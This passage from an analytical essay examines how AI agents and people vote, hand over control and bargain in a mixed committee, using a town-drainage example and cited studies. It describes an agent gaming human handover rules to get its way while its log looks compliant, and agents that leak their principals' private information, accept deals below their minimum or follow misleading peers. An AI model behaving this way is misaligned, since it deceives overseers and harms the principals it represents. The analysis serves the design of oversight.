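members. This is the effective number of voices. Four agents with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent voters, and a thousand of them would still count as less than 1.25.

The figure describes how much independent information the votes contain, not how often the majority will be right. Suppose each of the five participants is right 70% of the time, and the committee's two agents run on the same model and always vote alike, but the votes are otherwise independent. The majority is then right 78% of the time, compared with 84% if all five votes were independent. The three people would also reach 78% without the agents, so adding the agents doesn't make the majority more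 accurate, even though each agent is as accurate as each person.

Agents gain power when they always vote alike. In a majority vote of nine, four such agents lose only if all five people oppose them. If the people vote at random, the agents win 31 times in 32. When all nine vote independently and at random, each is on the winning side about 64% of the time. When the agents vote as a block, this falls to 53% for each person. People don't vote at random, so these numbers describe the power the rule gives each participant and don't forecast results. The agents need no plan to act together, and an observer could easily mistake their shared habit for a conspiracy.

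Researchers have measured such correlations in groups made up only of LLMs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven model families 3,000 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters. On one of the three sets of questions, their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two sets, the majority did worse than the best model. When all nine models agreed on a question in the first set, they were wrong 9% of the time.

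Some questions are hard for everyone, but Kohli estimates that this explains little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. If the models share one reading of an ambiguous sentence and most people read it differently, that also counts as a shared error, so the figures may exaggerate how often the models were simply wrong. However, a test in which the models chose the better of two answers also gave an effective number of about two.

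Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had more recent LLMs pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. They compared five small open models with six leading ones: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models.

| Voters | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
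| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent voters would. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of votes and raised the majority's accuracy slightly, though GPT, Claude and Grok still did better on their own. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the full group of eleven was the most accurate.

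*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It found higher correlations among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. Buying the landlord's agent and the maintenance agent from different suppliers may therefore help less than it seems.

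A group can vote for a wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

### Physicians and language models

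People can supply some of the independence that agents lack. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. Each physician and LLM could rank several possible diseases. A disease scored one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight. All physicians shared one weight, and each LLM had its own. The researchers set the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest.

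This scoring rewards agreement on the right answer even when nobody ranks it first. If two physicians and an LLM each put a different wrong disease first and the right one second, then with equal weights the right disease gets 1.5 points and each wrong one gets 1.

The five LLMs together outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding a single physician to an LLM improved its diagnoses, even though most of the LLMs were better than the average physician. Physicians listed the correct disease in 30% to 38% of the cases where an LLM had missed it altogether, and LLMs listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases a physician had missed. When both were wrong, a physician and an LLM were less likely than two LLMs to name the same disease.

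Groups also did better when one of the two best LLMs replaced a physician. But five physicians together missed the correct disease in only 22% of cases, and in most of those the LLMs missed it too.

This is good evidence that people and LLMs make different mistakes, but the physicians and LLMs diagnosed the cases separately, and software combined their lists later. Nobody stood to gain from a particular diagnosis, so every entry was an attempt at the right answer. The LLMs are also old, and adding a physician helped the best of them least, so the benefit may be smaller with current models. Zöller and colleagues add that the platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, and that the improvement is probably an upper limit on what to expect in ordinary practice.

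### Agreement that nobody privately held

The physicians and LLMs in that study answered without seeing one another's answers, whereas participants in a committee hear remarks before they answer and may guess from them what the others think.

In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested how such guesses affect agents, with no people involved. They wrote 480 scenarios about matters such as a suspicious bank transfer. Four agents running on the same model chose whether to let the case proceed, block it or send it for review. Each agent first decided alone. In a separate condition, each read comments that hinted that the group preferred a wrong option but didn't mention any votes, then decided and estimated what the others privately thought.

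All nine models in the experiment became less accurate after the comments. Accuracy fell least with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 78.7% to 66.0%, and most with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, from 77.0% to 29.2%. Depending on the model, agents misjudged what the others privately thought in 56% to 77% of their estimates. In 10% to 47% of scenarios, at least three of the four agents had been right on their own but no more than one was right after the comments, as the group moved towards a consensus that existed only in the comments.

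For some models, hints did more harm than open recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.2% after the hints and 70.0% after comments that recommended the wrong option outright. But the wording differed, so the hints may have been more persuasive. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the mistaken estimates caused the mistaken decisions. The researchers also wrote all the comments to mislead, so the drop measures how vulnerable the models are, and ordinary discussion may do less damage.

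Pressure also works when peers state their views openly. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment with agents only, in which one agent decided after reading the answers of five others. The researchers secretly instructed some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity where the right answer was "unknown" because the text gave too little information.

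| Peers arguing for a wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 94% | 90% | 79% | 64% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% | 47% | 24% |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini ignored one or two misleading peers but followed a misleading majority. A single peer could have more effect by writing at length. On some questions about people where the text contained the answer, three paragraphs from one misleading peer cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 14B by about 10 percentage points. In several tasks, a larger Qwen model also misled Qwen-based agents more easily than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is generally more capable.

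Part of this conformity may have been obedience rather than a response to social pressure, because Ko and colleagues instructed the deciding agent to base its answer on the other agents' responses. The agent also had no way to learn that some of its peers meant to mislead it. Ko and colleagues did not test groups that mixed people and agents, but they suggest testing whether agents yield more readily when they believe a consensus comes from people.

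### Weights and caps

If four agents provide about 1.2 independent voices, the committee could give them 1.2 votes between them. In a small group, however, a small change in this weight can determine whether the agents have any influence. With five people voting, the agents' side would win whenever at least two people agreed with it, or 81% of the time if the people voted at random. If the agents had 0.9 votes between them, they could never change a result, because any three people would outvote the other two and the agents combined.

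The committee needs an estimate of the correlation to set a weight, and making that estimate requires questions with known answers. Even then, a weight can reduce a block's power but can't add the information that the extra votes lack. Kohli tested established ways of weighting votes, and they closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when given the correct answers.

The right discount also depends on the pattern of errors. When a few voters share a weakness, the group's majority decisions can get worse even as the average correlation between its members falls. Hossain and colleagues tried one method that ranks decisions by how independent their supporters are, and another that counts only support from outside a group of voters with a known weakness. Neither was best in every situation. When they used a small set of trusted examples to choose a method for eight other datasets,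 they chose a plain majority vote each time.

A simpler rule caps all agents on one model at a single vote. Suppliers would have to disclose which model each agent runs on, and the cap would miss errors that different companies' models share. The cap can also be unfair. Suppose a tenants' association sends an agent that runs on the same model as the landlord's. The two agents may make the same mistakes about the bridge, but their principals want different things from the budget. The cap would halve each principal's say because they chose the same software. It makes sense for votes that express judgements but not for votes that express interests, and the ballots don't show which kind each vote is.

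### Sealed first ballots

If everyone writes down an answer before hearing the others, nothing the others say can change it. Sheshanarayana and colleagues recommend keeping these private first judgements. They also tested showing them to agents who had already read the misleading comments. Eight of the nine models returned to within two percentage points of the accuracy they had reached alone. Llama 3.1 8B became even less accurate, falling from 59.8% after the comments to 56.1%. Since disclosure mostly restored the agents' original accuracy without improving on it, the group could have saved time by counting the first judgements as votes.

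Sealed ballots prevent participants from copying each other's errors but do not remove errors they already share. Four agents running on the same model can make the same mistake even when they answer separately. Participants who never see other answers also lose a chance to correct their own. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who saw an AI system's advice corrected 35% to 47% of their initially wrong diagnoses, though they also gave up some correct ones. A committee can keep most of the benefits of both independent judgment and correction by collecting sealed ballots, revealing them and then allowing changes, as long as it keeps the original ballots in case an agent turns out to be faulty.

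Keeping votes secret permanently would protect the shopkeeper from a customer who dislikes her vote, but it would also hide the agents' votes, which the treasurer could otherwise use as evidence of their goals.

### Vetoes and approvals

A veto lets a person stop an agent's proposal without working out what the agent intends. Suppose agents make 100 proposals, of which 20 are bad. A careful reviewer stops 15 of the bad ones and mistakenly blocks 8 of the 80 good ones. The veto is worthwhile if letting a bad proposal through does more than about half as much harm as blocking a good one. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in ten at random also blocks 8 good ones but stops only 2 bad ones, so the harm from a bad proposal would have to be more than four times as great.

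When more people hold vetoes, more good proposals get blocked. If three people each hold one and each mistakenly blocks a tenth of the good proposals, independently of the others, only 73% get through. A veto also gives power to whoever loses least when nothing happens. If everyone with a stake has a veto, so does the landlord, and his agent could turn the vote into a negotiation by blocking any package that doesn't include the drains.

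Even a well-meaning final decision-maker may waste good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to an LLM had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. The trial shows that much of the value of an LLM's answers can be lost when people decide how to use them. It did not test a veto, because the physicians could ask the LLM whatever they liked and ignore the reply. In Zöller and colleagues' study, a fixed formula weighted the LLMs' answers whether or not a physician found them convincing. The two studies used different cases and measures, so the comparison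 is only suggestive.

Approvals fail less visibly when people have no time to check the requests. If the treasurer has two hours a week to check the maintenance agent's requests and each takes 20 minutes, she can check six. If the agent sends 40, she has to delay the other 34 or approve them unread. If she approves them, the minutes will record 40 human approvals. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests burden people, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They would let people limit an agent's tools, resources and scope in advance without specifying every action. For example, the committee could let the maintenance agent order repairs up to £2,000 without approval, so that the treasurer reviews only larger ones. That would save her time, but she would have to watch for a £10,000 job split into five orders.

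When one person reviews everything the agents produce, the committee overlooks whatever she overlooks. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, earlier research treated such human gatekeeping as peripheral, but it becomes central in mixed groups.

### Handing over control

Transfer of control means passing a decision from an agent to a person or back again. According to Mirsky and colleagues, strategies for doing this weigh the quality of each party's decisions against the costs of delay and coordination. Suppose the river is rising and the maintenance agent has to choose which drain to clear first. It would choose correctly 80% of the time, and the treasurer would 95% of the time. A wrong choice costs £20,000, so handing her the decision is worth £3,000 before counting any delay. Each hour of delay costs £1,000. She replies within an hour half the time and takes nine hours otherwise.

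If the agent hands over the decision and waits indefinitely, the delay costs £5,000 on average, so it would do better to decide alone. If it waits one hour and then takes the decision back, the delay costs £1,000 and the expected benefit is half of £3,000, or £1,500, so the handover is worth £500. A time limit therefore makes the handover worthwhile, but only if the treasurer knows that the agent will act after an hour.

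The 95% figure for her accuracy also assumes she understands the situation. If she decides from a two-line message on her phone and is right only 82% of the time, her decision is worth £400 more than the agent's, and waiting an hour for a 50% chance of getting it loses money. A fuller briefing might restore her accuracy, but the agent would usually write it.

A group can save people's time by consulting a second person only when the first person and the agent disagree. Zöller and colleagues suggest this method for diagnosis and call it a hybrid confirmation tree. If the treasurer and the agent are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they agree in 58% of cases. The shopkeeper decides the other 42%. If she is also right 70% of the time and errs independently of them, the result is correct 78% of the time, the same as if all three had voted on every question.

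The saving depends on the first two answers being independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the treasurer and the agent would agree on a wrong answer in nearly 20% of cases instead of 9%, and nobody would call the shopkeeper. Reading the agent's answer before giving her own would probably raise that correlation, so the treasurer should write hers down first.

An agent that controls the handover can also use it to get its way. If it favours the bridge, it can decide the easy cases itself and refer the awkward ones late on a Friday, when it expects no reply before the deadline. Its log would still record that it consulted a person every time the rules required. The committee can make this harder by setting the triggers and deadlines itself, and by ensuring that the default for unanswered requests is one the agent has no reason to want.

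## Bargaining towards a compromise

Suppose the committee votes to repair the drains. The cheapest route for the new pipe runs through the landlord's yard, but he can refuse to let the town dig there, and the contractor would then have to dig up the road. Using the yard would save the town £60,000, and closing it would cost the landlord £30,000 in parking rent. Any price between those two figures leaves both sides better off than no deal, and £45,000 would split the £30,000 gain equally.

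That compromise is obvious only to someone who knows both figures. The treasurer knows the town can pay up to £60,000, and the landlord's agent knows he needs at least £30,000. These are private values, and they depend on the disagreement outcome. If the contractor finds a cheaper way to dig up the road, the yard is worth less to the town, although the yard itself has not changed. Each side has to estimate the other's figure and has good reason to hide its own. If the treasurer admits to £60,000, the agent can ask for £59,000.

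### Why worthwhile deals fail

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining rules can fully solve this problem. The theorem covers one seller and one buyer of a single indivisible thing, such as the use of the yard. Each knows what it is worth to them and treats the other's value as an independent random draw from a range. The two ranges overlap, and every value in each is possible. The theorem also assumes that both sides care only about their average gain in money and carry out whatever they agree.

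Under these conditions, no mechanism (a set of rules that turns the parties' messages into a deal or no deal) can do all of the following:

- leave participation voluntary, so that each side expects no loss once it knows its own value
- run without money from outside
- make an honest report each side's best choice when it expects the other to be honest
- complete every trade in which the buyer values the thing more than the seller does

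The result also covers ordinary haggling, in which nobody reports honestly. For any bargaining game and any pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, a clerk could ask both sides for their true values, work out the outcome their strategies would have produced, and impose it. Anyone who could gain by lying to the clerk could also have gained by playing the original game differently.

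Giving both sides a reason to report their true values is expensive. To remove the treasurer's reason to understate the town's value, the clerk could charge her the lowest value she could have reported and still got the yard, which is the landlord's own value of £30,000. By the same logic, the landlord would receive £60,000, so someone else would have to supply the missing £30,000.

The impossibility result depends on the condition that every value is possible. Suppose the landlord's cost could only be £10,000 or £40,000 and the town's saving only £0 or £30,000, each with even odds. A fixed price of £20,000 would then allow every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite give this example in smaller units, and point out that even a small chance of the values in between makes full efficiency impossible again.

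### Splitting the difference

The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple game that shows how the loss arises. A buyer and a seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Let v be the buyer's value and c the seller's cost, in units of £100,000. Each side thinks the other's figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the treasurer always wrote down the town's true value, the agent's best request for a landlord with a cost of £30,000 would be about £53,000. It would lose some deals and get a better price in the rest. She has a similar reason to write down less than the yard is worth. In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, they use these formulas:

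seller's price = 2c/3 + 1/4

buyer's price = 2v/3 + 1/12

They therefore trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, or £25,000. In the yard example, the landlord's agent asks for £45,000, the treasurer offers £48,333, and they settle on £46,667. If the landlord's cost were £40,000, his agent would ask for £51,667, which is more than the treasurer's offer. A deal worth £20,000 would then fail even though both sides had bargained sensibly.

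A gap of d between value and cost has probability density 1 − d, so completing every worthwhile trade would produce an average gain of

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

The trades that actually happen produce

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

This is about 84% of the possible surplus. The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but only the small ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary, unsubsidised rules can do better in this example.

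A middleman can increase the loss that arises when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that, if both valuations are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a broker who controls the trade and maximises its own profit will arrange a deal only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The average total gain is then 1/12, half of the possible 1/6, and the broker keeps half of the 1/12. A company that supplied the agents on both sides could be in the same position as the broker.

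### What an opaque agent adds

Two people with private values would face these losses too. An opaque AI agent adds uncertainty about how it decides, what it is trying to achieve and whose interests it serves.

Suppose the landlord's agent always asks for his true cost, and the treasurer knows this. Her best offer is then two-thirds of the town's value. They realise 89% of the possible surplus, up from 84%, because the agent no longer bargains in the landlord's best interest. But the landlord's average gain across all negotiations, including those that fail, drops from about £7,000 to £3,700.

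Now suppose the treasurer is wrong about the agent. She makes the same offer, but the agent uses the seller's formula above. They trade only when the gap is at least £37,500, and realise 68% of the surplus. Private values alone cost them 16% of the possible gains, and her mistake about the agent's decision rule costs another 16%.

If the agent's supplier earns a commission on each deal, the agent may ask for £40,000 to make a deal more likely. A treasurer who trusts the seller's formula would conclude that the yard costs the landlord £22,500, when it really costs him £30,000, and would offer too little at the next negotiation.

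An agent's manner is a poor guide to its aims because designers can choose the two separately. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting agents' warmth and dominance to chosen levels to test theories of negotiation. They argue that an agent can stay warm with a hostile opponent, which people find hard. In a competition they describe of more than 180,000 negotiations between LLM-based agents, warmer agents did better on all the main measures. Suppliers therefore have a reason to make their agents warm whether or not those agents intend to concede anything.

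### People across the table from agents

Few experiments have people bargain directly with agents. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) used a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. People played with another person or an algorithm. Some algorithms imitated people, some maximised their own gains, and some came with no explanation.

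People generally treated the explained and unexplained algorithms alike, and much as they treated other people. A responder who wants only money has little use for an explanation, since she should accept any positive offer, however the proposer arrived at it. An explanation should be more useful to a proposer, who has to predict what the algorithm will accept. The lack of a general difference therefore suggests that people may not use information about a decision rule even when it could help them.

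People were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. But in the three-player experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, calling the "AI" players delegates did not significantly change what they earned.

Bargainers have to predict more when there are more rounds. Suppose the treasurer and the agent have £20,000 to divide, and the sum falls to £10,000 after one refusal and £5,000 after two. The treasurer makes the first and third offers, and the agent makes the second. In the third round, the treasurer could demand nearly all of the £5,000. The agent would therefore have to offer her about £5,000 in the second round, keeping the other £5,000. Knowing this, she can offer the agent a little over £5,000 at the start and keep almost £15,000. Her opening offer depends on how she thinks the agent would behave in rounds they may never reach.

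In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) studied a three-stage alternating-offers game in the laboratory. Participants bargained in real time with either a person or a GPT-based agent. In one condition, a person benefited from the agent's earnings.

Vaccaro and Curhan cite this experiment as evidence that bargaining with AI differs from bargaining with people, and Ozkes and colleagues' experiment as evidence that the two are similar. They call the evidence mixed. It is also less direct than their list of studies suggests, because one study never put people and agents in the same group and another examined LLM-based agents negotiating autonomously.

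Labelling an opponent "Human" or "AI" can affect a player's offer before the player has seen that opponent bargain. In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, players labelled "Human" who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.3 of the 12 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labelled "AI" also favoured "Human" opponents, by 3.2 points to 2.6. The difference showed little sign of changing over ten rounds.

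Since no AI was playing, these offers reflect what players expected of AI or thought it deserved. Players could also leave one opponent out, which may help explain why labels mattered in this game although Ozkes and colleagues found little difference between human and algorithmic opponents. The gap averaged 0.80 points when the two opponents had different labels and 0.49 when they had the same one. Choosing between a "Human" and an "AI" seems to have widened the gap without being its only cause.

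### Trading chips with private values

In the chip-trading study by Qian and colleagues, each of three players started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for each other colour. The players took turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each game had nine proposals. If both opponents accepted, the software chose one of them at random to make the trade.

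Each of the 216 people played two games and received their gains from one game in cash. Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to LLM-based agents and to Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that track how likely each possible value is. For comparison, they calculated the largest total gain that would leave no player worse off.

In games with three colours, people reached 59% of that total and GPT-4o agents reached 62%. Across versions of the game, Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80%, and agents using Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 42% to 45%.

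The offers differed more than these totals did. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o agents sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and such early trades often left them without the chips they needed to accept better offers later. Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave and had many offers refused.

A Bayesian agent could learn from a refusal because it assumed that the others would accept any profitable swap. If it offered three green chips for two blue ones and both other players refused, it concluded that each of them valued a blue chip at 75 cents or more. This inference was sound because its opponents were Bayesian agents that followed the same rule. The agents had to learn one another's values but already knew how the others decided. A person might refuse the same offer because it seemed unfair, and the agent would then draw the wrong conclusion.

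Qian and colleagues see no reason to expect the Bayesian method to work as well in real negotiations. The study had no groups that mixed people and AI agents, and its LLMs were all from 2024, so the results can't show how a person would do against a current agent.

### Agents that give their position away

Newer LLM-based agents don't always guard private information or use it to their advantage, at least when they bargain with each other. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested bargaining in which the seller knew something that the buyer didn't. It reports that the buyer gained more than the seller with all five models, although an economist would expect the seller to profit from knowing more. The buyer's lead was 41% of the available surplus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, 33% with GPT-5.2, 19% with GPT-5.5 and 17% with the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

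*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared AI negotiators with human ones and found that AI sellers running on three small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. People settled near the middle of the bargaining range, at $230,000. Two of the models tended towards the seller's minimum of $225,000, even when playing the seller.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied LLM-based buyers in a supply chain. Their truthful disclosure rate averaged about 50%, and their deceptive disclosure rate was between 1% and 4%. Another LLM classified the messages, and the paper treats the deception results as exploratory.

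An agent that reveals private information can get a worse deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) repeated the same negotiations with one added sentence that revealed such information. Where both versions ended in a deal, the added sentence reduced the agent's gain by about 0.3 on a normalised scale. The landlord might never know about such a loss. Even in Project Deal, where people saw the goods they ended up with, those with weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

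Agents also differ in whether they consider what the other side can do. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), ten LLMs proposed how to divide money, and only five offered more when the recipient could refuse than when the recipient had to accept. The treasurer would have to know which model the agent runs on, as well as what the landlord wants, to predict an opening offer.

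### Knowing who is blocking the deal

In a larger negotiation, a participant may secretly want no agreement. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM-based agents, negotiating without people, could identify such a saboteur and whether doing so helped them reach a deal.

Five agents negotiated over a project with five issues and four options for each. A proposal needed four votes to pass, counting the proposer's own. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum score below which it should prefer no deal. One agent, the saboteur, secretly tried to prevent any agreement while making plausible objections. The four honest agents always had at least one package that suited them all and that they could pass without the saboteur's vote.

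The same five agents bargained over 20 projects. After each one, they rated how much they trusted one another, from 0 to 1, and some groups were told how to use these ratings when proposing and voting. The table shows how often groups reached a deal when the agents chose their own criteria for trust. "Hard bargainers" are honest agents that hold out for more than their minimum.

| Model and honest agents | No ratings | Ratings only | Ratings and instructions |
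|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

The agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth project, in the groups with two hard bargainers, they gave it their lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the rating method. But without instructions, no rating method significantly increased agreement. With instructions, the Grok agents made significantly more deals in both kinds of group.

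Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as how much more often agents could agree if they made the best use of the ratings they already had. To estimate it, they took the ratings that Grok agents had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had instructions. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. Random ratings with the same instructions did not significantly improve agreement compared with having no ratings.

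Many negotiations failed by one vote. A proposal could pass despite one refusal, so once the saboteur refused, every honest agent had to accept. In groups with two hard bargainers, about 90% of the failed Gemini negotiations with trust ratings included a proposal that suited all four honest agents but failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting it. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases did it recognise that its own vote was therefore decisive.

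Holding out can still be reasonable. Suppose a proposal is worth 77 points to an agent, no deal is worth 67, and the agent hopes for a later proposal worth 92. Refusing is the better choice if the chance of getting the better deal is above 10/25, or 40%. A saboteur lowers that chance because any later proposal will need the votes of all four honest agents. In a town committee, the chair could point this out before each vote: "If the landlord's agent refuses, this passes only if everyone else accepts."

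Agents could also mistake stubbornness for sabotage. With a scoring method based on fixed criteria, Gemini agents ranked an honest agent below the saboteur in about 10% of comparisons. When they voted on a proposal from an agent they distrusted, that agent was usually an honest hard bargainer.

### Sharing a common risk

A group may also have to decide who pays to prevent a loss that would affect everyone. Suppose six households by the river have £10,000 each, and each can contribute £1,000 to a flood wall. If at least three contribute, everyone is safe. Otherwise there is a 90% chance that they lose everything in a flood. Contributing raises a household's average payoff only if the chance that its contribution decides the outcome is greater than 1,000/9,000, or about 11%, so each household has to predict what the others will do.

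*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) simulated mixed groups of six in this kind of dilemma. The simulated people copied whoever was earning more, while the agents contributed with a fixed probability throughout.

The simulated people compensated for the agents. When a group needed three contributions and had three agents that always contributed, the people had no reason to contribute. When the agents never contributed and the risk was high, the people contributed more. When a group needed five contributions, generous agents instead encouraged people to contribute by making the target achievable.

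In the equations, either all the agents in a group contribute or none do, which might suit copies of one program but not agents that decide separately. If three agents each contributed 80% of the time, independently, all three would contribute at once only 51% of the time. The simulated people also learned from results and did not have to infer what an unfamiliar agent intended. The simulation therefore shows how people might respond once the agents' behaviour is familiar.

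Terrucha and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with mixed groups of three real people and three agents. These groups avoided the loss no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more on average. This fits the idea that people contribute less when agents help.

A household that wrongly expects the agents to pay saves £1,000 but risks a flood, while the opposite mistake may waste £1,000. If people can't tell whether the agents will pay, the difference in cost between these mistakes is a reason to contribute. But the agents' owners would then benefit from keeping the agents' intentions hard to read.

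### Rules that reward truthful reports

A group can reduce the need to guess at intentions by choosing rules under which no one gains by lying. The simplest is a posted price. If a neutral valuer sets a price of £50,000 for the use of the yard, the treasurer and the agent only have to say yes or no. Neither can get a better price by answering falsely, whatever the other does.

With the ranges used earlier, this rule realises a surplus of 1/8 out of a possible 1/6, or 75%. That is less than the 84% of the split-the-difference equilibrium but more than the 68% realised when the treasurer misread the agent's decision rule. A poorly chosen price lowers the share, for example to 48% at £80,000. If the maintenance agent set the price, the treasurer would again have to work out its intentions.

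A clerk could do better by collecting both values in confidence and approving a trade only if v exceeded c by at least 1/4, at a price of (v + c + 1/2)/3. In the yard example, that price is again £46,667. Each side does best by reporting honestly if it expects the other to do the same, and together they realise 84% of the surplus. Both must trust the clerk to keep their reports private and to block deals that it can see would benefit both sides, if the total gain is less than £25,000.

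With outside money, every worthwhile trade could go ahead. The town would pay the landlord's reported cost, the landlord would receive the town's reported value, and the county would cover the difference. Each side would then do best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reported. The county would pay £16,667 per negotiation on average, which is as much as the trades are worth. If one company supplied both agents, the agents could report a value of £100,000 and a cost of £0. The town would then get the yard free, and the county would pay the landlord £100,000.

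These mechanisms also assume that an agent knows its principal's value. An agent that wrongly believes closing the yard would cost £50,000 will honestly report that figure, and a good deal may fail. If two agents estimate values with the same model, the assumption that the values are independent may not hold.

Some agents don't meet the basic requirement of refusing a deal that leaves their principal worse off. In Sarker and colleagues' tests without trust ratings, GPT-5.4-Mini with its reasoning mode off reached agreement in 99.5% of negotiations, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its minimum, was 67.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, that rate was zero. Newer models can make the same mistake. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a price of $55 while noting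 that this gave it a negative surplus, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

Relaxing the theorem's assumptions can also help. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop the assumption that a person's gain from a trade just adds to her money. They show that fully efficient trade is then generally possible if private information does not affect preferences too strongly. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* considers traders who do not play equilibrium strategies, and suggests that studying them might lead to mechanisms that depend less on exactly what the traders know. Both papers concern traders in general, so their assumptions would need to be tested for any particular agent.

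The landlord could run such a test himself. He could raise the stated cost of closing the yard from £30,000 to £35,000, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's confidential report rises by £5,000. He could also limit what the agent can sign. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, a check built into the software removed nearly all unauthorised agreements by one model but did not change what the agent disclosed. Such a check would stop the landlord's agent from accepting £25,000 for the yard, but not from telling the treasurer that the landlord would take £30,000.

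## Promises and announced plans

A maintenance agent tells the committee, "If you fund the drains, I'll start on them in September." The agent loses nothing by sending this message and isn't obliged to follow through. Economists call such messages cheap talk. People can still learn from cheap talk, depending on what the speaker gains if they believe it.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin describe two tests for an announced plan. The first is whether the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. The second is whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it was true. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who announces that he will go for the stag passes both tests, because a hunter who planned to catch a hare would gain nothing by misleading the other. If hares were easier to catch while the other hunter was away after the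 stag, a hunter who planned to catch a hare would also announce the stag, and the announcement would be uninformative. The maintenance agent's promise to start on the drains has the same weakness, because an agent that meant to move the money to the bridge later would also make it.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

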